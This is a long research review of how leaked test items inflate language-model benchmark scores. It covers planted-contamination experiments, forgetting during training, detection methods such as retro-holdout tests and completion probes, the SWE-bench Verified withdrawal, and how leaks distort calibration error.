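The gain from four copies grows from 6 points in the smallest model to nearly 16 in the two largest. The larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so each copy was a smaller share of their data, but their greater capacity to memorize at least made up for that.

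The researchers also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. With training text fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, the gain from twelve copies fell from 18 points with twice the Chinchilla amount of training text to nothing detectable with 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

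They did not measure the effect of a single copy in these runs, but they infer from the 15-point gain at four copies that one copy could add as much as 3 points in the 774-million-parameter model. In preliminary experiments, a single copy often made a difference of one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

A leaked question could help a model answer a similar unseen one, which would undermine this design. Benchmarks contain many near-duplicates, so the researchers removed these first. They also checked for spillover on the 10,000 unseen questions, where a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% and a clean one scored 41.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues saw a large spillover when they fine-tuned on half of a benchmark, but none that large occurred here.

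### Forgetting

More training text could weaken a leak by making it a smaller share of the data or by causing the model to forget the leaked items. To find out which, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount and confined the leak to the second of the 15 portions. After one further portion, the leak still raised accuracy, however many times the questions had been repeated. After five, the model did no better on leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on unseen ones.

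The later training text has to be new to fully erase the effect of a leak. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the model's advantage in loss on the leaked items shrank but then leveled off above zero.

A similar test on OLMo-7B started from a checkpoint partway through the model's original training. Training on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 training steps, or 13% of the remaining run, removed 87% of that gain. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and the other two kept a gain of about 2 points. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo followed nearly the same forgetting curve on about a sixth as much text, which matches the ratio of the models' sizes. This suggests that the text needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size, although two models are weak evidence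 for a general rule.

### Weight decay and the estimate for Llama 3

Part of the forgetting comes from the training algorithm. A common one, AdamW, shrinks all of the model's weights slightly at each step before adjusting them to the new text. The adjustment made when the model saw a leaked item therefore shrinks too. After T more steps, the share of it that remains is

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

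where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is a setting called weight decay. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003%, and about 5% remains after 100,000 steps.

To test whether this matters in practice, Bordt and colleagues continued training the contaminated small model with four values of λ. Higher values made it forget faster. In all four cases, it forgot the leaked items sooner than the formula predicts, presumably because training on new text also overwrites old adjustments. Forgetting occurred even without weight decay.

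The formula needs only the training settings, so the researchers could apply it to models they could not afford to train. They estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

These two figures are extrapolations, because the researchers assumed a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama 3 405B and their largest contamination experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model. An early leak can also leave a trace that the formula misses, because all later training builds on the weights it changed. The Chinchilla multiple is also less reassuring. If the model trained on the 15 trillion tokens usually given for Llama 3, it received less than twice its Chinchilla amount, well short of the five further portions that completely erased the leak in the small model.

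Even if the estimate is right, forgetting the first 10% of the run would remove only about one in ten copies of a leaked item, because shuffling normally scatters the copies across the whole run. Bordt and colleagues also found that items spread evenly through training raised accuracy more than items clustered near the beginning or the end, and Kocyigit and colleagues found the same in translation.

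### Capacity and incentive

*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that leaks can have large or negligible effects because a model memorizes a test set to the extent that it has enough parameters to do so and that memorization noticeably lowers its training loss. The paper relates the benchmark score to the dose, defined as the benchmark's share of all pretraining tokens, and this relationship changes with model size.

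In simplified form, the incentive follows from the definition of average loss:

incentive = benchmark's share of training tokens × loss saved per benchmark token

This result is derived rather than fitted to data, but it shows how much corpus size matters. One hundred copies of the MATH test set contain about 140 million tokens, which was 2% of the training data for the largest model in the MATH experiments described earlier. If memorizing them lowers the loss by 3 units per token, the average training loss falls by 0.06. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same copies would lower it by about 0.00003, which is about 2,000 times less.

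A model trained on 15 trillion tokens usually also has far more capacity, which counteracts dilution. We can't tell from the incentive formula which effect is larger. In Bordt and colleagues' table, growing capacity more than offset dilution up to 774 million parameters. Beyond that size, the gain from four copies stayed level.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the total amount a model memorizes levels off near a fixed limit. Once the training data exceed that limit, the model stores less about each text, and more general knowledge replaces some of what it had stored about individual texts. A leaked test item in a large corpus therefore shares the model's limited capacity with more text.

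The effect of a leak depends on when the leaked data appears in training, as well as on its share of the training tokens. Two leaks with the same share can have very different effects on the finished model if one comes at the beginning of training and the other at the end.

### The Hubble models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested dilution in larger models. It compared pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was clean. The other trained on the same corpus with test items and other texts, such as book passages and biographies, added. Each test item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

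When models were trained on five times as much text, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies of the test data on nearly every task. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones from the same number of copies. Both results fit the explanation based on capacity and incentive. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

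The later paper on correcting contaminated scores gives figures for the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens (3.7 times the Chinchilla amount). Wei and colleagues simulated tests in which 30% of the items had leaked, so dividing the gap between the contaminated and clean scores by 0.3 gives the approximate gain on the leaked items.

| Benchmark | Error in score, 16 copies | Error in score, 64 or 256 copies | Implied gain on leaked items |
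|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (two options) | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | 10 and 15 points |
| MMLU (four options) | 6.4 points | 13.1 points | 21 and 44 points |
| PopQA (short written answers) | 11.6 points | 24.0 points | 39 and 80 points |

With one copy, the error on MMLU was 1.8 points, which implies a gain of at most 6 points on the leaked items. The errors are root-mean-square values that include some random disagreement between the two models, so they slightly overstate the average inflation, which matters most with one copy.

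A leak may raise scores more on a test where it is harder to exploit. PopQA scores rose most, although one would expect a model to need more exposure to write an answer than to choose one, probably because they had more room to rise. Guessing gets half of a two-option test right and almost none of a test with written answers, so a model that recalls the answers gains more on the written test.

Room for improvement also explains why the same dose can have different effects within one benchmark. When the leaked 30% were MMLU questions that were easy for the clean model, 64 or 256 copies changed the score by 0.5 points. The change was 10.3 points for questions of medium difficulty and 29.2 for hard ones, close to the 30-point maximum. More of the questions would be easy for a stronger model, so the same leak should inflate its score less, even if it memorizes every item.

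The doses in both the Hubble models and Bordt and colleagues' models range far higher than a web corpus is likely to contain. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of filtered web text for their benchmark questions and found no substantial match for most of them. The rest usually had fewer than ten matches, some of which contained only a background passage or the answer options without the solution. Low doses are therefore the most relevant to accidental leaks, but their effects are also the hardest to measure.

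### Timing and wording

Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models with all the added text confined to one part of training. When the text came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it. When it came in the last quarter, the model had memorized more than when the text was spread throughout training. This conflicts with the finding that evenly spread copies have the largest effect, but the comparisons differ. Bordt and colleagues sorted items by their average position within a run, while Wei and colleagues moved all of the copies. In all of these studies, early leaks faded most.

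The wording of a leak mattered too. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased MMLU questions, and these models failed to answer the originals. Some WinoGrande items leaked in a multiple-choice format, but the test used a fill-in-the-blank format, and accuracy on those items fell as the number of copies rose. These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains on MuSR after fine-tuning on paraphrases. The kind of training again probably explains the difference, since the Hubble models were trained on short questions and answers scattered through a huge corpus, without worked solutions.

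### Removing items at random

Most developers can't train an uncontaminated copy of their model for comparison, so they look for inflated scores by removing suspect items from the test. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this method on SpeLangy, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that answers spoken questions. Some of SpeLangy's training data came from questions that a program had collected from web pages, which could plausibly have included test items. The researchers compared removing the contaminated items with removing items at random and found no significant inflation.

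Removing any items will change the score a little, so the evaluator needs a random comparison. The evaluator removes the same number of randomly chosen items many times and records the score each time. If removing the suspect items lowers the score more than nearly all of the random removals do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In the running example, removing the 300 leaked items lowers the score from 72% to 60%, while removing 300 random items typically shifts it by about 1 point, so the leak would be obvious. But suppose only 10 of the 1,000 items leaked, and the leak raised the model's accuracy on them from 60% to 80%. Removing them would lower the score by 0.2 points, while removing 10 random items typically shifts it by 0.16. The test would probably miss this leak, but the leak would also have hardly affected the overall score.

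Random removal doesn't control for difficulty, so it can miss a real gain on leaked items that are harder than the rest. A null result from this test is therefore weaker evidence than one from paired models.

### Leaks after pretraining

All the evidence for forgetting comes from pretraining, where a huge amount of new text follows an early leak. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data, so a leak there makes up a larger share of the data and has less time to fade. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, three copies of six benchmarks made up 27% of the fine-tuning examples, while one copy of 10,000 questions made up about 0.003% of the tokens in Bordt and colleagues' 774-million-parameter run. That gap is far too large to be explained by the difference between counting examples and counting tokens. Neither experiment tested how much clean fine-tuning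 would erase such a leak.

The account fits reinforcement learning even less well. The incentive in *The Contamination Paradox* is a reduction in the loss on the text, whereas reinforcement learning trains on rewards. A single leaked problem may also produce many rewarded attempts, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much the model trained on it. To measure the effect, researchers would need paired models that differ only in whether the reinforcement-learning problems included test items. They would then train both models further on clean problems to see how quickly any gain fades.

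Later training may also undo forgetting, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's models. Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting only during pretraining, so the effects of leaks their models appeared to forget might have returned after later training.

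## How inflated are scores on widely used benchmarks?

Most developers keep the training data of their released models secret, so estimates of inflation in these models rest on weaker evidence than experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models on test data. The estimates range from 0 to 25 points. In the most carefully matched comparison, a 2024 study of school mathematics, some models scored up to 8 points lower on new problems, while the leading models showed almost no drop.

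Researchers look for inflation in three ways. If the training corpus is available, they can search it for test items and compare the model's accuracy on items with and without a match. They can also write new items that resemble the old ones and measure how far the score falls. Both methods estimate the inflation in points, but the estimate is correct only if the two groups of questions are equally hard. The third way is to look for behaviour that would be unlikely without exposure to the test, such as completing a question from its first half. This also works when the training data is secret, but it doesn't measure how many points the exposure added.

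### Searching the training data

Singh and colleagues searched the training corpora of seven older open models (four Llama 1 and three Pythia) for 13 benchmarks. Their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), gives each question an overlap score. In the version that worked best, this is the share of the question's tokens in the longest run also found in the corpus, ignoring runs of fewer than eight tokens. Questions with overlap scores above a threshold count as leaked, and the estimated performance gain is how far the model's benchmark score falls when they are excluded.

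Developers had usually fixed one threshold in advance, and many reported that leaks made little difference. Singh and colleagues instead tried many thresholds for each model and benchmark, and kept the one with the highest value of

z = estimated gain / standard error of the score on the unflagged questions

The estimated gain from contamination for the largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval. It was at least 10 points on MMLU and on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. The Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points on the benchmarks where their scores rose. Three benchmarks showed no effect in any model, although up to half of the questions in two of them had matches in the corpus.

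The larger estimates are probably too high. Choosing the threshold that gives the strongest result tends to select favourable noise as well, and the chosen thresholds were low. On MMLU, a question counted as leaked for the Llama models if a single matching phrase covered about 8% of it. One GSM8K question concerns a boy who assembles 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles, and the corpus contained a phrase about 73 motorcycles and a different number of cars. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues consider this a likely leak, and someone may have published a variant of the question, but the larger models' better arithmetic could also explain the result.

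Differences in question difficulty can also exaggerate these estimates. If half of HumanEval counted as leaked, a gain of 18 points would mean that the model scored 36 points higher on the leaked half than on the other. Common, simple tasks are easier to solve and more likely to share phrases with a web corpus, so some of that difference would exist without any leak. Singh and colleagues call their analysis correlational for this reason, and warn that searching over many overlap measures can favour the ones that flag easy questions.

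The largest Llama 1 model trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. Current models usually train on far more, so these figures are a poor guide to them.

### Writing the test again

A matched test built after the original became public is sometimes called a retro-holdout. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built one for GSM8K. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, which human annotators wrote without help from language models after seeing three GSM8K problems that required the same number of steps. A second group solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. They then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

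They also tested whether the two sets were equally hard. Nineteen people were shown four old problems and one new one, and they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones in the same time. The new problems were therefore no harder for people, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a large drop in a model's score.

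The largest drop in accuracy on the new problems was 8 points. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the gap between two tests of this size is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 1 or 2 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 8.

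Leaks probably explain part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36). Developers can also overfit a benchmark without a leak, for instance by choosing the training recipe that scores best on it or by generating training problems in its style. A matched test measures the combined effect of leaks and overfitting, which is what someone needs to judge a model's ability, but it is a less direct measure of contamination.

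Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the leading models had been trained on GSM8K. They suspected that these models were good enough to solve new problems even if they had been, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on new problems, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the training data of just one model. This fits the Hubble experiments, where leaking questions barely raised scores if those questions were already easy for the clean model.

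GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF, a much larger gap, but the comparison is less reliable. To build MMLU-CF, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept 20,000 of the 2.7 million multiple-choice questions they extracted from public websites. They reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, in about half of the eligible questions, replaced one option with "None of the other choices".

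That gap of 14.6 points is not an estimate of inflation, because the new test was designed to be harder. The leading models were all scoring close to 90% on MMLU, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 9 and centred their selection on 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions were rated below 4. The "None of the other choices" option also makes a question harder, since the model has to reject three specific answers instead of recognizing one.

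Comparing the gap between models removes some of this problem, because a harder test should lower every score. Among the larger models, the gap ranged from about 11 points for Gemma 2 27B to almost 19 for Qwen2-72B. Llama-3-70B and its successor Llama-3.3-70B make a closer comparison, since they have the same size and come from the same developer. The newer model scored 4.3 points higher on MMLU, at 86.3%, but 0.1 points lower on MMLU-CF. Whatever produced the gain on MMLU did not carry over. Contamination could explain this, and so could tuning for MMLU's format or a greater sensitivity to the altered options. (ConStat, one of the detection methods covered later, formalizes comparisons between models across two tests.)

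MMLU-CF also has a built-in check for future leaks. Half of its questions are public and half are secret, and the two halves are similar in subject and difficulty. At release, models' scores on the two halves differed by no more than about a point. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The secret half may still be contaminated, though, because the original questions came from public websites.

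### Completing half a question

Rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning should improve a model, but several teams found that random rewards also raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The same random rewards did little for Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether Qwen2.5 was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or whether it had memorized the tests.

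Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. This table shows how often the model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. A general Qwen2.5 model was given only the start of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the problem, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. The mathematics model in the table correctly answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems and 2.0% of truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release.

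This is strong evidence of exposure, because the comparison includes problems that the model cannot have seen. Difficulty can't explain it either, since even an expert mathematician could not guess the missing numbers in a problem. But the test does not measure how many points contamination adds to a score, because the model could have solved some of the problems it recalls without having seen them.

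To test whether leaked problems explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. The problems combine whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in expressions that take 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 more, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems. Accurate rewards improved performance steadily, beyond the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

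Wu and colleagues also derived a mechanism from the training formula. The algorithm limits how much each update can change a token's probability, here to 20% of its current value in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% can drift to 60% or 40% before it meets a limit, and under random rewards the corrections at the two limits roughly cancel out. A token at 85% would have to reach 102% to meet the upper limit, which is impossible, so only the lower limit applies and the corrections push the probability up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on a memorized test is often the right answer.

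However, the mechanism depends on the model's confidence, which can come from having mastered a skill rather than having memorized the answers. RandomCalculation doesn't fully separate these explanations, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty. The answers often have many decimals, so the researchers based the reward on how close the model's answer was, instead of giving the usual 1 or 0. Other researchers had suggested that random rewards bring out useful habits that Qwen already had, such as reasoning in computer code. New competition problems would have tested that explanation more directly.

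Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the Qwen models adapting to the standard chat format. The untuned models scored much lower when the evaluator wrapped questions in that format, and much of the improvement during training only brought them back to roughly the scores they already achieved without it. Attributing the whole gain to better reasoning or to recall would therefore overestimate their contribution.

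### Filling in the blanks in MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) audited six models for contamination on MMLU in March 2026. They took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and used two fill-in-the-blank tests. In one, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct and asked it to write the missing one. In the other, they hid a long word in the question. They flagged a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option's tokens or the exact hidden word.

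They tested whether wording mattered on another 100 questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which describes what the question is about instead of naming it. For "When did the Suez Canal open?", an indirect version might ask when ships could first use the waterway between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Indirect wording | Questions flagged |
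|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 72.5% |

The average flagging rate of 72.5% is not the share of MMLU that the models had memorized, because a model can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and some missing options from the other options. In MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, for example, the four options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong" for two actions, so anyone who sees three of them can write the fourth. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14.2% of the time on average. Reddy M and Karmakar compare their rates with the chance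 of guessing at random, which is close to zero, but the useful comparison would be with rates on new questions in the same style, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

The 7.0-point drop on indirect wording is also hard to interpret, because an indirect question takes an extra step of reasoning and would be harder even for a model that had never seen the original. The paraphrases are a fairer test, and accuracy on them fell by 5.1 points on average. But GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on them, perhaps partly because it wrote them. The audit's flagging rates don't predict the drops. Llama-3.3-70B lost 14.6 points on indirect wording and GPT-4o lost none, although the audit flagged slightly fewer questions for Llama.

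The numbers have problems. In a second set of averages, by subject, the drop on indirect wording is 11.5 points instead of 7.0 for the same six models. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing and never filled in a blank exactly. A fault in how Reddy M and Karmakar's program read its answers seems more likely than their explanation, that the model stored the test in a compressed form. GPT-4o's 58.8% is also far below the 88.0% that Zhao and colleagues reported for it on all of MMLU, and the choice of subjects may not explain the whole gap.

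The audit also included a web search, and for 13.8% of the 513 questions, the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate the resulting gain at about 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying the accuracy by the share of leaked questions and by an assumed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it. The audit gives good reason to suspect that models have seen many MMLU questions, but very little information about how much this raised their scores.

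### Answering without the question

A model that can choose the right option without seeing the question may have memorized the options during training. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 open models for this on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Qwen2-72B answered 48.8% of MMLU questions correctly from the options alone, about twice the rate expected from guessing. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it.

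Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models were not just favouring certain positions. Keeping the correct option but replacing the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions cut Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest that models recognize the original combination of options.

They then deliberately contaminated Llama-2-7B by training it on questions from 15 MMLU subjects, and tested it on those subjects and 15 others with the questions removed. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in the leaked subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% in the others. In further experiments on three benchmarks, accuracy without the question rose with the number of leaked items (correlations above 0.9).

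These experiments show that contamination can cause this behaviour, but not that it did so in the 17 released models, which may have relied on clues in the options. A correct option is sometimes longer or more precise than the others, or the only one that doesn't fit with the rest. Swapping in wrong options from other questions disrupts such clues as well as memory. The model's score also rose by almost 9 points in the subjects that had not leaked, which suggests that it learned some general clues.

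Cao and colleagues then removed every question that any of the models could answer too easily without seeing it. They shuffled the options four times and removed the question if a model chose correctly at least twice. Qwen2-72B scored 70.2% on the remaining MMLU questions, down 12.5 points. This drop overstates the inflation because the filter removes questions that models get right for any reason, including luck. A model guessing at random would choose correctly at least twice on 26% of questions, and testing 17 models gives many chances for a question to be removed this way. Llama-2-7B's score fell by 17.6 points to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, though its result on the full benchmark suggests that it knew some of the material.

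### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks, and it became a standard part of model announcements. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same.

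One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks over up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model could recall or how many points this added to its score.

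The other reason was that many tests were unfair. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

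The two problems interact because a model that remembers the original fix can meet a hidden requirement that an honest solution would miss. One task required a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI identified 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although they were almost impossible to solve from the description, and these account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. That is a rough indication of the possible inflation, since some of the 31 may have been good guesses and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks. A programmer who had read the release notes would know about edit_only too, so it is debatable whether all such knowledge is illegitimate.

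The flaws also make high scores hard to interpret. If none of the roughly 82 flawed tasks were solvable, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where the research group publishes its own results, now labels the benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

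That rise shows why a lower score on a new test doesn't necessarily mean that scores on the old one were inflated. When SWE-Bench Pro was new, leading models scored some 50 points lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified, but much of that gap probably reflected harder tasks, which better models then learned to solve. The new score doesn't purely reflect ability either. OpenAI's automated review classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, including about 4% of the benchmark where the tests were too lenient. If the other broken tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could honestly score above about 77%. The models that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them by inferring the hidden requirements, by luck or from memory.

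In the essay *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (November 2026) asks leaderboard operators to publish their leakage checks, the hidden requirements in their tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the flawed tasks would remove those where inside knowledge helps most, but a model could still have memorized the rest.

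## Does contamination make a model look better or worse calibrated?

Leaked test items can make a model look either better or worse calibrated. The model tends to look better if its confidence rises along with its accuracy on the leaked items, or if it was already clearly overconfident. It looks worse if its confidence was about right or too low and stays the same after the leak. These effects follow from the formula for the calibration metric. The evidence from language models is indirect, because a literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that planted a leak and then measured calibration separately on leaked and unseen items.

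### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident model is right more often.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and adds up the gaps:

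ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 400 with a confidence of 0.5. If it gets 80% of the first group and 55% of the second group right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The formula drops the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

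Sampling noise also raises the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers are spread evenly over ten confidence bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 questions and about 0.06 on 300. A small group of leaked items will therefore tend to have a higher ECE than a larger group of unseen ones, even if the leak had no effect.

The number of bins also matters. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) shows that narrow bins track confidence more precisely but contain fewer answers, which makes the accuracy in each bin noisier. The analysis favours a number of bins that grows with the cube root of the number of examples. The paper's experiments used the cube root itself, which would give ten bins for a test of 1,000 questions.

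### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Evaluators usually either read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its answer, for example to the letter of the option it chose, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "85%".

Stated confidence and token probabilities can give very different calibration results. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the opposite on MMLU, where the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.17 with token probabilities and 0.51 with stated percentages.

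Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the model's confidence in all four options, while Michael and colleagues scored only the chosen answer. Michael and colleagues also let the models reason before answering, which distorts token probabilities. Once a model has written that the answer is C, it assigns almost all the probability to the letter C, even if its reasoning was weak. ECE values from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

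A leak should affect token probabilities most directly. In the MATH experiments, even a single copy of the test made the reference solutions more probable. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a detection method that relies on a related effect. Showing a model further examples from a dataset usually raises its confidence on new data but lowers it on memorized data.

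A model's stated confidence is less closely tied to what it has memorized. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced stated confidence back to training examples and found that it can depend on text that mentions confidence but is unrelated to the question, especially in OLMo2-13B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' stated confidence averaged about 18 points higher when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Models also round the numbers they state. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the numbers from chat models were multiples of 5%, so a slight gain in certainty may not change the stated number.

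It is therefore likely that a leak changes token probabilities more than stated confidence, but none of these studies tested this.

### What the leak does to ECE in the running example

In the running example, the model gets all 300 leaked questions and 60% of the other 700 right, which raises its score from 60% to 72%.

Suppose the model would have answered every question with a confidence of 0.8 if nothing had leaked. It would have been overconfident, with an ECE of |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.20. If the leak raises its confidence to 1.0 on the leaked questions, its confidence there is exactly right, and

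ECE = 0.3 × |1.0 − 1.0| + 0.7 × |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.14

Now suppose the model was well calibrated, with a confidence of 0.6 on every question, and that the leak changes its answers but not its confidence. All 1,000 answers fall in one bin, where accuracy is now 0.72. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.12, and the model looks underconfident, although its confidence still matches its accuracy on new questions.

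This table also includes the other combinations.

| Confidence without the leak | ECE without the leak | ECE if confidence rises to 1.0 on leaked items | ECE if confidence doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (overconfident) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 (well calibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 (underconfident) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

When confidence rises to match recall, the leak makes calibration look better or leaves it unchanged. When confidence doesn't change, the effect depends on how confident the model already was. In this example, a model whose confidence was below 0.66, halfway between the clean and observed scores, looks worse calibrated after the leak, while a more confident model looks better calibrated.

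The lowest ECE after a leak in the overconfident row, 0.08, is also the most misleading. In that case, the model is too confident by 0.20 on the unseen questions and not confident enough by 0.20 on the leaked ones. Because all the answers share a bin, these errors largely cancel out. The mixture formula for accuracy therefore becomes an inequality for ECE, provided that the bins stay the same:

observed ECE ≤ f × ECE on leaked items + (1 − f) × ECE on unseen items

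The model's calibration error on unseen questions is the same in every column of the table. Someone who plans to use the model on new questions needs that number, but the ECE for the whole benchmark can be higher or lower than it.

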